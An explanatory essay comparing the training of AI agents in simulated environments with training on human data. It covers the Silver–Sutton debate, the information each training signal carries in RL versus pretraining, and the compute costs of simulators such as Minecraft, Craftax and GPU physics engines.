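# Training AI agents in simulated environments and on human data: compute, fidelity and existing abstractions

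## What counts as a simulated environment and what counts as human data

An AI agent is a system that chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, such as a chess program or a program that books a flight by clicking through an airline's website. Programmers cannot specify in advance what an agent should do in every situation, so they train it by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside a neural network, until its choices improve. Training draws mainly on two sources. An agent can practise in a simulated environment, or simulator, which is a program that takes the agent's action and returns the next observation and, usually, a reward. It can also learn from human data, meaning the text, images, video, code and recorded actions that people have produced. Most leading agents of 2026 learn from human data first and then practise in simulators. Researchers disagree about whether human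 data is necessary, and one company has raised 1.1 billion dollars to train agents without it.

### The basic terms

Most of the examples here use chess. The observation is the position on the board, and the reward is a number that scores how well the program did, here +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In reinforcement learning (RL), the program learns by trial and error, and moves that led to reward become more likely in later games. In self-play, its opponent is a copy or an earlier version of itself. A program that learns from scratch starts with random parameters and sees no human games, so it plays very badly at first. In imitation learning, the program learns to reproduce grandmasters' moves from a library of their recorded games. Pretraining is broader, in that a model learns to predict a large body of data, usually human data, before it trains on particular tasks. For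 example, a language model learns to predict the next word across much of the web before it learns to answer questions.

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A program that plays well after 1,000 games is more sample-efficient than one that needs a million. Compute efficiency is how little computation the learner needs, measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication, and multiplying a 1,000-by-1,000 table of numbers by a list of 1,000 numbers takes about two million of them. A learner can be efficient in one way but not the other, since a program that calculates for an hour before each move may need few games but a great deal of computation. The pass rate, p, is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, so three successes in ten attempts gives p = 0.3.

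Fidelity is how closely a simulator matches the target world in the respects that matter for the skill. A simulator for landing aircraft needs accurate aerodynamics but not realistic passengers. When a robot walks in 95 of 100 simulated trials but only 70 of 100 real ones, the 25-point difference is the transfer gap. A world model is a simulator that is learned instead of programmed by hand. A network learns to predict what follows an action, such as the next camera image after a car turns left, and an agent can then practise inside the predictions. An abstraction is a representation that drops detail and keeps what is useful across many tasks. Words, numbers and subgoals like "get to the airport" are all abstractions.

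Agents are trained in simulators because learning by trial and error involves many mistakes. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports a panel at which the particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad imagined an agent steering the magnets of the Large Hadron Collider, where one mistake would send the protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe. Another panellist, Kyle Cranmer, said that reinforcement learning works well where experiments are fast and almost free. Simulated experiments often meet those conditions, which are rare with real equipment.

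### Where the signal comes from and how the learner uses it

People who contrast "simulation" with "human data" often have two differences in mind at once. The first is whether the training signal comes from people or from a program. The second is whether the learner predicts or copies that signal, or acts and receives a score. A signal from either source can be used in either way.

| | Signal from people | Signal from a simulator |
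|---|---|---|
| Prediction and imitation | A language model learns to predict the next word of web pages | A network learns to predict the next frame of a physics simulation |
| Trial and error | A chatbot tries out answers and human raters score them | A chess program plays against itself and the rules score the game |

The mixed cells matter because an argument that holds for one axis is easily misapplied to the other. The chatbot with human raters learns by trial and error, yet Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, count it as part of the "era of human data". They object that a rater judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the agent gets no reward for a strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. This is an objection to the source, so more trial and error would not answer it. The network that predicts a physics simulation is not limited by human behaviour,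 but it never acts, so it never learns where its own choices would lead.

The table also leaves out the physical world as a source of data. Silver and Sutton use "experience" for any data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment, real or simulated. They treat simulation as an earlier era, in which agents mastered closed problems with precisely defined rewards but failed to progress to open-ended ones. Experience can include human data. As they remark in a footnote, a dog learns entirely from experience, and people are part of what it experiences. In their cake example, an expert's advance judgment of the recipe and an eater's report of whether the cake was tasty both come from people, but only the report measures a consequence of using the recipe.

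### Hard cases

The table sorts training steps and not whole agents, most of which pass through several cells on the way to being useful.

Self-play looks like the purest case of trial and error in a simulator. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from scratch. People invented the rules, but no human game entered the training. The twelve openings that people play most often all turned up in AlphaZero's own games anyway. So the signal came from the simulator. The way AlphaZero used the signal is less pure. For each position the network outputs a set of move probabilities **p** and a value v, its estimate of the final result. A search then looks ahead from the position, guided by those outputs, and arrives at better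 move probabilities **π**. When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third, weighted by a constant c, keeps the parameters small. A program that imitated grandmasters could use the same second term with the grandmaster's move in place of **π**. AlphaZero therefore learns partly by imitating a stronger version of itself, the network combined with search. It also learns by trial and error, because the updated network plays the next games and the rules determine their results.

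A language model practising in a coding sandbox (an isolated computer on which it can run programs) also belongs in the bottom right cell. It writes and runs code, and tests check whether the code works. But the model has already been pretrained on human data, it writes in programming languages that people designed, and people have usually set the tasks and the tests. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language, also combined human data with experience. According to Silver and Sutton, it started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking program. This thousand-to-one ratio doesn't settle how much the human proofs contributed, because an agent that could prove nothing at the start would have had no successes to learn from.

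Training an agent with a world model built from human video involves both human data and a simulated environment. The network first learns to predict footage that people shot. An agent then practises by trial and error inside the resulting simulator, whose quality is limited by that footage. Some human video, such as dashboard-camera footage, is closer to a measurement of the physical world, while a cooking video is closer to a demonstration because it records what the cook decided to do. A lot of video is both. Silver and Sutton would instead have the agent learn its world model from its own interactions and keep correcting it, which removes people from both steps.

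Text written by another model is the most common kind of synthetic data. If one model learns from human text and a second learns to predict the first one's output, the second gets human data indirectly, errors included. But when a proof checker filters out the false proofs, the remaining set contains information that no person supplied. So to classify synthetic text, we need to know who or what determined which of it to keep. In Sequoia's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the RL researcher Khurram Javed says that people decide, and that they are the bottleneck. When the host, Sonya Huang, objects that the model's measured error could be used to decide, he asks who would produce the data if the engineers at all the AI companies went on vacation. This seems a fair description of much current practice, but it is weaker as a point of principle, since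 a proof checker, once written, works without people.

### Degrees of "no human data"

AlphaZero meets one of the stricter definitions of "no human data", but people still supplied a good deal. Silver and colleagues say that it had the rules and no other knowledge of the game, so Harris is wrong to write that it learned without anyone teaching it the rules. The rules determined how finished games were scored and how the network represented the board and the moves. The researchers also scaled the random noise that makes the program explore to the typical number of legal moves in each game. They adopted a type of network that suits Go, where the rules treat every part of the board alike, and conceded that it suits chess and shogi less well. They also chose the games and trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on RL and games, points out that a network trained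 for chess cannot play Go well.

AlphaZero received knowledge of what its task was but almost none of how to do it well, such as which moves were good. The task is easy to state in chess, because the rules fit on a page and the reward is beyond dispute. For most useful work, stating the task is itself laborious. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent asked to improve somebody's fitness could take its reward from heart rate, sleep and step counts, with the user's satisfaction correcting the mix over time. Choosing those measures still requires a person to know that they bear on fitness.

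The claim to use no human data can therefore mean quite different things, and it helps to place an agent on a rough scale:

1. People supply the rules, the reward and the interface. AlphaZero is here.
2. They also design a series of tasks or worlds that lead the agent from easy skills to hard ones.
3. They add a modest stock of demonstrations, as with AlphaProof's hundred thousand proofs.
4. They pretrain the model on a large share of what humanity has written, and practice in environments comes afterwards.

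Only the first two levels use no human data in the usual sense. At the second level, the choice of tasks can still contain a lot of hidden human knowledge.

### The main positions

In their essay, David Silver, who led RL research at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of the field and a Turing Award winner, argue that agents should learn mainly from experience. Their reasoning is roughly that imitation can bring a system up to human competence but is unlikely to take it further in many important subjects. In mathematics, coding and science, they say, developers have used up or will soon use up most of the data that could still improve a strong model, and new theorems and technologies are by definition not in the data. A fixed method of generating synthetic data would not help for long, because an improving agent would outgrow it. The agent therefore needs data that improves as it does,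 which its own experience can provide. They add that human data carries human mistakes. An agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and only contact with the world could have corrected it.

The weakest step in Silver and Sutton's argument is the one about data running out, because they call the slowdown demonstrable but give no measurement of it. A larger difficulty is how far their conclusion extends. A ceiling on pure imitation is a reason to add experience but not to remove the human data, and AlphaProof, their own leading example, began with human proofs. They do not claim otherwise, and write that a small amount of human data may make a large amount of autonomous learning possible.

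Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, goes further. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, describes the plan as RL without pretraining or imitation, by an agent "in a world built to teach it", which would discover everything for itself, from motor skills to science. Huang and Lin are partners at Sequoia, which co-led the company's first investment round, so this is an investor's account. Their main evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that surpassed its predecessor after DeepMind removed the human games from its training. Silver also gave a reason largely unrelated to performance in a talk reported by Harris: giving a system what humans already know leaves open the deepest question, how it can learn to solve problems for itself. One can accept this as a research aim and still doubt that it is the quickest way to a capable agent. Because people would build the agent's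 world, the plan belongs at the second level of the scale, not the first.

It is unknown whether the plan works. Ineffable Intelligence raised a seed round of 1.1 billion dollars in April 2026, Europe's largest ever, at a valuation of 5 billion dollars, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) reports that the company had no established commercial product at the time. In June it chose Google Cloud for its computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By early September it had hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues, but it does not appear to have published any experiment.

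Sutton has taken a different approach from his co-author. He and Javed founded Oak Lab, in Toronto, to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. In the Sequoia interview he calls synthetic data a big mistake because, he argues, the world is vastly more complex than any program that imitates it. He and Javed call this the big world hypothesis. When Huang said that some self-driving companies train mostly in simulation and do well, Javed asked how many engineers it took to build the simulator and repeatedly find and fix its differences from real roads. He would rather the agent made those fixes. He sees value in simulators if agents make them from their own experience, which is a real disagreement with a company that plans to develop its agent in a purpose-built world.

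Oak Lab objects to human data less strongly than its reputation suggests. In the same interview, Sutton says that prior knowledge can help and there is nothing wrong with it, and Javed is content with any amount of pretraining. They object that learning stops afterwards, because a language model's parameters stay fixed while people use it. In *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh similarly summarizes Sutton's case as being that language models cannot learn on the job, and that an agent that could would need no special training phase. Sutton does doubt that imitation is basic to intelligence. A child who hears the word "Paris" has to find the muscle movements that produce it, because nobody can show the child which muscles to use.

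Others think human data is the most efficient place to start. The Decoder reports that many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, still expect language models to go a long way. Alfred Lin, Huang's co-host, argued that the human brain has hardly changed in 10,000 years, but people have accumulated knowledge all that time, and a pupil learns it much faster from school than from experience. In technical terms, a learner with no idea what to try succeeds too rarely to learn from its successes, but it can learn what to try from human data. Silver and Sutton accept much of this, writing that knowledge from human data reduced the need for exploration and gave language models a breadth that the game-playing agents lacked. Javed replied to Lin that agents should learn from human culture too, as one part of their experience, but that somebody had to come up with the ideas in that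 culture, and current systems lack the skill of forming new ones.

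## How much a training step can teach

Whether an agent should start from human data depends partly on how much each training step can teach it. Sample efficiency and compute efficiency are both relevant, but the debate over RL usually focuses on a third measure, information per unit of compute, which is the number of bits the training signal delivers per FLOP. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

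The three measures can rank two methods differently. Suppose an agent can learn to fix software bugs either by practising or by reading worked examples. Practice takes 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), and each attempt gives one bit of information, pass or fail. Reading takes a million examples of 100 tokens each, at 3 bits per token. Practice needs fewer samples and less computation (10 million tokens instead of 100 million), but reading provides 30,000 times more information per token. If each attempt took a million tokens, practice would still need fewer samples but ten times as much computation as reading.

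The measure that matters most depends on what is scarce. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) points out that computation remains a bottleneck in simulation, while data efficiency often becomes the limit in a real environment.

Information per unit of compute is the product of two quantities:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

RL on long tasks collects few samples per FLOP because the agent has to finish a whole attempt before it gets a reward. Each sample also contains little information, since the reward is often only a pass or a fail.

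### The right answer and the verdict

Learning that an event of probability q has happened yields −log₂ q bits of information. An event that was certain to happen yields zero bits, the result of a fair coin toss yields one, and a one-in-a-thousand event yields about ten.

Now suppose a model has to produce a single token, and it gives the right one a probability of p. In pretraining the model then sees the right token and gains −log₂ p bits. In RL it picks a token and learns only whether it was right. With probability p it passes and gains −log₂ p bits, and with probability 1 − p it fails and gains −log₂(1 − p) bits. On average it gains

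H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An untrained model that chooses among 100,000 tokens gives each a probability of 0.00001. Seeing the right token provides 16.6 bits of information. Learning only whether its guess was right provides about 0.00018 bits, some 92,000 times less, because the guess is nearly always wrong and the result is therefore predictable. The model would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of hitting the right token at least once.

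| Pass rate p | Bits from the right answer, −log₂ p | Bits from pass or fail, H(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

A verdict can't yield more information on average than the right answer, because anyone who sees the right answer can work out the verdict. The verdict seems to yield more at p = 0.9 only because the two columns measure different things. The middle column gives the information from one particular answer turning out to be correct, while the right-hand column is an average over passing and failing. When both are averaged, a model that gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gets 1.49 bits from seeing the right one and 0.91 bits from a verdict on a guess drawn from those probabilities. When there are only two possible answers, the yields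 are equal, because "wrong" identifies the other one.

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a personal blog post, reports 60 small training runs that tested this on the task of memorising one number between 1 and N. Theory predicts that a learner who sees the number needs a fixed number of episodes, while a learner who is told only "right" or "wrong" needs a number proportional to N. The post reports that the results matched this prediction. However, it describes the feedback at one point as "too high/too low", which would make the task far easier. If each guess splits the remaining range evenly, each answer halves it, so 17 guesses are enough to find one number among 100,000.

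A learner that almost always fails learns almost nothing from being told that it failed. This holds for single guesses, but extending the argument to a whole training run requires an assumption about how computation relates to pass rate. Some people assume that every tenfold rise in the pass rate takes the same amount of computation. A learner that climbs from p = 0.00001 to p = 0.5 by verdicts alone would then use about 85% of its computation below p = 0.1, where each verdict yields less than half a bit. That assumption is shaky, because the usual scaling laws relate computation to prediction error and not to pass rate. If each tenfold cut in the failure rate took the same amount of computation instead, much more of the run would fall at high pass rates.

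### Attempts that run to a million tokens

The one-token example leaves out the length of an attempt. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated the effect of length in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AI Governance Initiative, 2025). For pretraining, he starts from an upper limit of about 16 bits per token. He estimates that this falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is, and to about 3 bits for most of pretraining, when the model can also use the preceding text to predict the next token.

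He checks this figure against GPT-4. He estimates that its parameters occupy about 3 × 10¹³ bits and that its training data was about 10¹³ tokens, which again gives 3 bits per token. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because it shows only that the network could store 3 bits per token, not that it learned that much.

For RL, Ord uses the published reasoning lengths of DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems step by step. Its first version used about 12,000 tokens on each competition mathematics problem, and its May 2025 version used about 23,000. A pass-or-fail reward gives at most 1 bit per attempt, so the model receives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. Longer tasks give even less information per token. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, allowed OpenAI's o3 model 16 million input and output tokens per task. Ord guesses that about a million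 output tokens would be typical for tasks that take a person an hour and a half.

| Training signal | Most bits per token | How many times more pretraining gives |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, for most of the run | about 3 | 1 |
| Pass or fail after 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| Pass or fail after 1,000,000 tokens | 0.000001 | 3,000,000 |

These ratios assume a pass rate of 50%, which is the best case for RL. At a pass rate of 1%, the verdict yields only 0.08 bits, and the ratio of 30,000 rises to about 370,000. The ratios also count every token equally, although generating text uses the hardware less efficiently than reading it. Shorter attempts narrow the gap, which Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* puts at a factor of about 1,000 for attempts of a few thousand tokens.

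Even a full RL training run provides little information. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a sister model of R1, on 5.3 million attempts, so the verdicts contained at most 5.3 million bits, according to Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. At 3 bits per token, pretraining provides that much in about 1.8 million tokens, roughly the length of a dozen novels. RL has still produced models that solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. *How Well Does RL Scale* links the poor returns to extra RL computation with this shortage of information, though a constant shortage would only delay progress, not change its rate.

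### How much of the information a model needs

Ord stresses that his figures are upper limits. A model may learn less than the signal contains, and what it learns may be more or less useful. Thinking Machines Lab tested how many parameters a model needs to store what it learns from RL. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's existing parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. If RL provides few bits of information, a very small set should be enough to store them.

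In the lab's runs on mathematics problems, training only the smallest standard LoRA addition worked as well as training the whole model. That addition has about 3 million parameters for a model of 8 billion. One of the runs made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, so its verdicts contained at most 320,000 bits. In supervised learning, where the model learns to predict the tokens of worked answers, small additions ran out of capacity and fell behind full training.

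*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shrank the addition much further. It trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 7,500 school mathematics problems while changing only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The model's score rose from 76% to 91%. The run made four attempts at each problem in each of three passes through the data, so the verdicts could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. The 13 numbers can hold only 208 bits, so most of the available information was unnecessary for the gain.

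Supervised training with the same 13 parameters reached only 83%. With 120 parameters, RL reached 95% and supervised training 84%. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each training signal separates useful information from irrelevant detail. If a model makes k attempts at a problem and each earns a reward R, the rewards contain at most k·H(R) bits, but all of those bits concern success. Over many attempts, whatever helps correlates with reward and everything else averages out. A worked solution doesn't mark which details matter, so the model has to learn the wording along with the method. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the training signal, because the RL model learned from its own attempts and the supervised model learned from solutions it had not written.

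Thirteen numbers can't contain the rules of arithmetic, so the skill must have been mostly in the model already. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Meta's Llama needed more parameters for the same gains. The size of the gain also depends on the set-up. In the paper's runs on harder problems, the same Qwen model is listed as starting at 88% on the school problems, which left little to improve. Across six mathematics tests in those runs, training 13 parameters still achieved about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion.

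A larger objection to counting bits is that most of the bits in pretraining have little to do with any given task. Ord concedes this, giving the exact wording of a hastily written online comment as an example of low-value information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) develops the objection further. It argues that predicting every token moves the parameters in many directions, most of them irrelevant to the task, while a reward moves them only towards success. Its best evidence is that RL improves a model more than supervised training on the model's own successful attempts does. Supervised training gives a signal at every token, so it should do much better than RL if the number of bits were what mattered. However, the essay cites no measurements for this comparison or for its claim that RL often brings strong gains in as few as ten steps.

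*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) gives a controlled example using parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 50 zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. Changing any digit changes the answer, so counting only some of the digits doesn't help. A network that started from random parameters did better with next-token prediction followed by RL than with next-token prediction alone, and it improved rapidly during the RL stage.

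None of this helps an agent that starts from scratch. The 2026 essay accepts that RL supplies few bits but argues that these are enough only when the model is already close to the skill. Learning a language from scratch would take far too many bits. Early game-playing agents had to learn everything through RL, and the essay gives this as the reason they needed so much practice and gained little from larger networks. If the essay is right, the information argument is a serious problem for Ineffable Intelligence's plan to train without human data, but only if the agent learns mainly from occasional rewards.

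Ord hypothesizes instead that RL succeeds by teaching narrow skills in depth, and that the shortage of information shows up as a lack of breadth. Practice at one Atari game usually hindered DeepMind's agent at others, though DeepMind had hoped it would help. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind when choosing the data. The experiments with tiny additions don't test Ord's hypothesis, because their models were trained and tested only on mathematics.

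### Getting more from each attempt

Developers can get more learning from each training step by choosing tasks of the right difficulty. In a common form of RL for language models, the model makes several attempts at the same problem and learns from the differences between their rewards. As *Self-Distilled Reasoner* notes, the learning signal vanishes when all of the attempts pass or all of them fail. With eight attempts per problem, this happens about 92% of the time at a pass rate of 1%, but less than 1% of the time at a pass rate of 50%. Self-play automatically keeps the difficulty close to this second level, because the opponent improves along with the agent.

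*Policy Information Capacity* (Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to check in advance whether rewards will be informative. It measures the mutual information between an agent's parameters and its total reward in an episode, which is how much the reward reveals about the parameters that produced it. If agents with very different parameters all score zero, their scores give no reason to prefer one to another.

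A finer reward also contains more information. Ten equally likely grades give 3.3 bits instead of one. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory give 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Another option is a value function, a network that estimates the final result of an attempt before it ends. This raises samples per FLOP, because the agent can learn without finishing every attempt. Value functions work well in games, but according to the 2026 essay, they have done worse than simpler methods in language models.

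AlphaZero had a much denser signal than wins and losses, because its network also learned to match the search's move probabilities at every position. It also shows a limit of the information argument. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so a reasoner with unlimited computation would gain no information by playing. Self-play still teaches an agent with limited computation a great deal, because it works out consequences that the agent couldn't otherwise reach, and the formulas for bits don't count that computation.

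Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* tested denser feedback directly. In this method, a student model writes its own attempt and a teacher model grades every token. The reward for a token is

log π_teacher − log π_student

where each π is the probability that the model in question gave to that token. A token that the student thought likely and the teacher thought unlikely earns a penalty. The lab first trained a model by RL on mathematics problems, and then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched its teacher in under 10 updates, where RL had needed 70. It used 50 to 100 times less computation, partly because it could learn from shorter attempts and smaller batches.

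That is a large saving, but far smaller than the ratio of bits, since attempts in this kind of run can be thousands of tokens long. It also leaves out the compute RL had already used to find a good strategy. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that occasional rewards are most useful for a model that can explore and discover better behaviour, while grades on every token are better for passing that behaviour on to a smaller model.

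In another run, the lab trained the student on a single mathematics problem. The student attempted it 5,120 times over 20 updates and came close to the teacher's performance on a separate test. This took only a small fraction of the problems that training normally requires, but it used more computation than practising on varied problems.

### Learning from observations

An agent can also learn by predicting what it will see. When a coding agent runs a program and gets a 200-token error message, a pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information. Learning to predict the message as well can provide up to 600 bits, assuming 3 bits per token. In *Latent learning* (2025), agents in a simulated grid world were trained to reconstruct their visual and textual inputs as well as to earn rewards, so they received a training signal even when no reward came.

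The difference in bits therefore comes from the kind of feedback, and either people or a simulator can provide either kind. A chatbot user's thumbs up or thumbs down is human data, but it carries at most one bit for a whole answer. A physics simulator that returns a new image after every action supplies far more bits without any human data.

Most of those bits may be useless. An uncompressed colour image of 256 by 256 pixels takes up about 1.6 million bits. If it shows a chessboard, fewer than 240 bits can record which piece, if any, is on each square. The rest describe the grain of the wood, the lighting and the shape of the pieces, none of which affects the best move. Successive video frames also repeat most of their content, so each adds far less information than its size suggests. An agent that tries to predict every pixel can spend much of its computation on moving leaves and camera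 noise.

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* treats this as a design problem, in which the agent's efficiency depends on what information it seeks, how it seeks it and what it retains. How much of a frame is useful depends on the task. The movement of leaves is noise to an agent learning to drive, but an agent learning to fly a drone could use it to judge the wind. Written text has less irrelevant detail because writers leave most detail out.

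## What simulated experience costs

A simulator has to compute much of the detail that writers leave out. For some agents this computation makes up nearly the whole cost of training, and for others it hardly matters. The cost of a training run is roughly

N × (C_sim + C_act + C_learn) + B

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes. For each step, C_sim is the computation used to run the simulator, C_act the computation used to choose an action, and C_learn the computation used to learn from the result. B is the cost of building the environment, which is mostly labour, so the computation has to be converted into money before B can be added to it. If five runs share an environment, each run's total includes a fifth of B.

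The usual estimate for pretraining is simpler. A model with P parameters that learns from T tokens needs about

6 × P × T FLOP

Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to change each parameter takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, in which case P counts only the active parameters.

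Training a language model by RL takes about 2P operations to generate each token and another 6P to learn from it. The total of 8P is not much more than the 6P per token of pretraining. The larger differences are in C_sim and B. Pretraining needs no simulator, and people wrote most of the text for other reasons. An AI company therefore pays to collect and filter the text but seldom for the labour of writing it, which is partly why human data looks cheap.

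### A worked example from Minecraft

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, estimated in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that the game Minecraft needs about 500 billion operations a second. The game advances 20 steps a second, so each step takes about 25 billion operations. Sempere was arguing that an estimate of the computation needed to re-run evolution had left out the environment.

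If a small network with 10 million parameters plays the game, each choice takes about 20 million operations, so running the game takes 1,250 times as much compute as making the choice. Even if the network learns from every step four times, the game takes nearly 100 times as much compute as the network.

Now suppose the player is a language model with 100 billion active parameters, which writes 1,000 tokens before each action. Each choice takes about 200 trillion operations, 8,000 times as many as running the game. Training on those tokens takes another 600 trillion. A simulator that needed no computation would therefore reduce the total by only about 0.003%.

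By the same figures, the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4 could run Minecraft for about 1.3 million years, with no agent in it. This uses an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Sempere's figure is an upper bound on the game's compute, not a measurement. He added the peak speeds of a recommended processor and graphics card, and noted that he didn't know how much of that capacity the game uses. If it uses a tenth, the simulator still needs 125 times as much compute as the small network, and the language model needs 80,000 times as much as the simulator.

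However, operation counts are a poor guide to speed. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) ran Minecraft on a desktop computer with a far more powerful graphics card than the one in Sempere's estimate, but got at most 133 steps a second, less than seven times the game's normal speed.

### Thousands of copies on one chip

Matthews and colleagues measured six environments on the same machine. The last column converts their speeds into the time a billion steps would take.

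| Environment | Steps per second, at best | Time for a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Craftax-Classic | 405,618 | 41 minutes |
| Craftax | 266,961 | 62 minutes |
| Procgen | 7,638 | 1.5 days |
| NetHack | 5,628 | 2 days |
| Crafter | 1,580 | 7 days |
| Minecraft | 133 | 87 days |

All the speeds include the agent's learning except Minecraft's, which was measured with random actions and so makes the game look faster than it would be in training. Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and Craftax-Classic is nearly the same game as Crafter. Craftax-Classic runs 257 times faster than Crafter because it was rewritten so that 4,096 copies run on a graphics processor (GPU) alongside the agent. In a typical older set-up, the game runs on a CPU and the neural network on a GPU, and data passes between them throughout training. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task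 Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) attributes much of the delay to these transfers, and says that moving everything onto the GPU cuts training from days or weeks on thousands of CPU cores to hours on a single GPU.

A GPU runs simulations quickly only when it performs the same operation on many copies of the simulator at once. *ReForge* (2026) shows this with a video-streaming simulator. Advancing all the copies by one step took about 3.4 milliseconds for any number of copies up to 65,536, because most of that time was spent starting the calculation. With only a few copies, the GPU was therefore slower than a single CPU core. It matched one core at about 1,000 copies and the whole 48-thread CPU at 16,384, and was 11.7 times faster than the whole CPU at 262,144.

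Running more copies of a simulation in parallel produces more experience per second, but it doesn't make any one copy run faster. In *SmallSatSim* (2026), which simulates small spacecraft, going from one copy to 4,096 raised the total from 4,500 steps per second to 10.9 million, while the speed of each copy fell from 225 times real time to 134. Parallel simulation therefore suits a learner that can use thousands of short attempts at once better than one that needs a single long run.

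Running in lockstep also wastes some computation. Craftax-Classic always computes the maximum number of zombies and cows, even when none are near the player. Because any copy might finish its game at any step, the standard method also generates a new world for every copy at every step and throws away more than 99% of them. Matthews and colleagues instead generated one new world for every 16 copies, which roughly doubled Craftax's speed. Memory is another limit. In *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), a simulator for surgical robots, memory use rises roughly in proportion to the number of copies, and adding an object mid-run can require rebuilding the scene.

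### Contact, cameras and generated frames

Simulating objects that touch takes a lot of compute. The simulator has to find every point of contact and work out the forces together, since a push on one object changes the forces on its neighbours. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators on one consumer graphics card without drawing any images. One of them, Genesis, simulated a moving robot arm at 11.1 million steps a second but a stack of 27 falling cubes at 22,340, about 500 times slower.

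The slowdown depends heavily on the software. Isaac Lab, a simulator from the chip company NVIDIA, ran 1.85 million steps a second with the arm and 472,000 with the cubes, only about a fourfold drop. A fast simulator can also simulate physics poorly. Madrona was the fastest of the seven with the falling cubes, but in a separate collision test it left cubes about two metres from where real ones had come to rest.

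Rendering camera images often takes more computation than simulating the physics. According to *Isaac Lab* (2025), eight GPUs trained a robot arm to open a cabinet at over 1.6 million steps a second when the agent received measurements such as joint positions. Tasks with visual sensors ran more slowly, and rendering usually took most of the computation. The most realistic type of camera ran out of memory above 48 copies of the environment, while simpler types allowed several thousand. Craftax likewise runs about ten times faster when the agent receives a list of what is on each square instead of a picture.

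Developers can avoid some of this rendering by training a teacher policy and a student policy. The teacher learns by RL from the exact state of the simulation, without images. The student learns to imitate the teacher's actions from images alone. Isaac Lab presents this mainly as a way to avoid the difficulty of learning to see and act at the same time, but it also means that only the student's training needs rendering.

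A world model generates each frame with a neural network. If the network has 10 billion parameters and produces 1,000 tokens per frame, each frame takes 2 × 10 billion × 1,000, or 20 trillion, operations. That is 800 times Sempere's ceiling for a step of Minecraft, and a model that refines each frame in several passes needs several times more. But a frame full of colliding cubes takes only as much compute as a frame of an empty room, and nobody has to program the behaviour of cloth or water. Generated frames make economic sense where a conventional simulator would run very slowly or take a lot of work to write, provided they are realistic enough for the skill being trained.

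### Paying for idle hardware

Running commands and tests in a coding sandbox usually needs little computation, but it takes time. A test suite that occupies one CPU core for a minute might perform a trillion operations. A GPU capable of 1,000 trillion operations a second could have performed 60,000 trillion in that minute if it hadn't been waiting for the result. Developers pay for hardware by the hour whether or not it is busy, so leaving the GPU idle can cost far more than running the tests.

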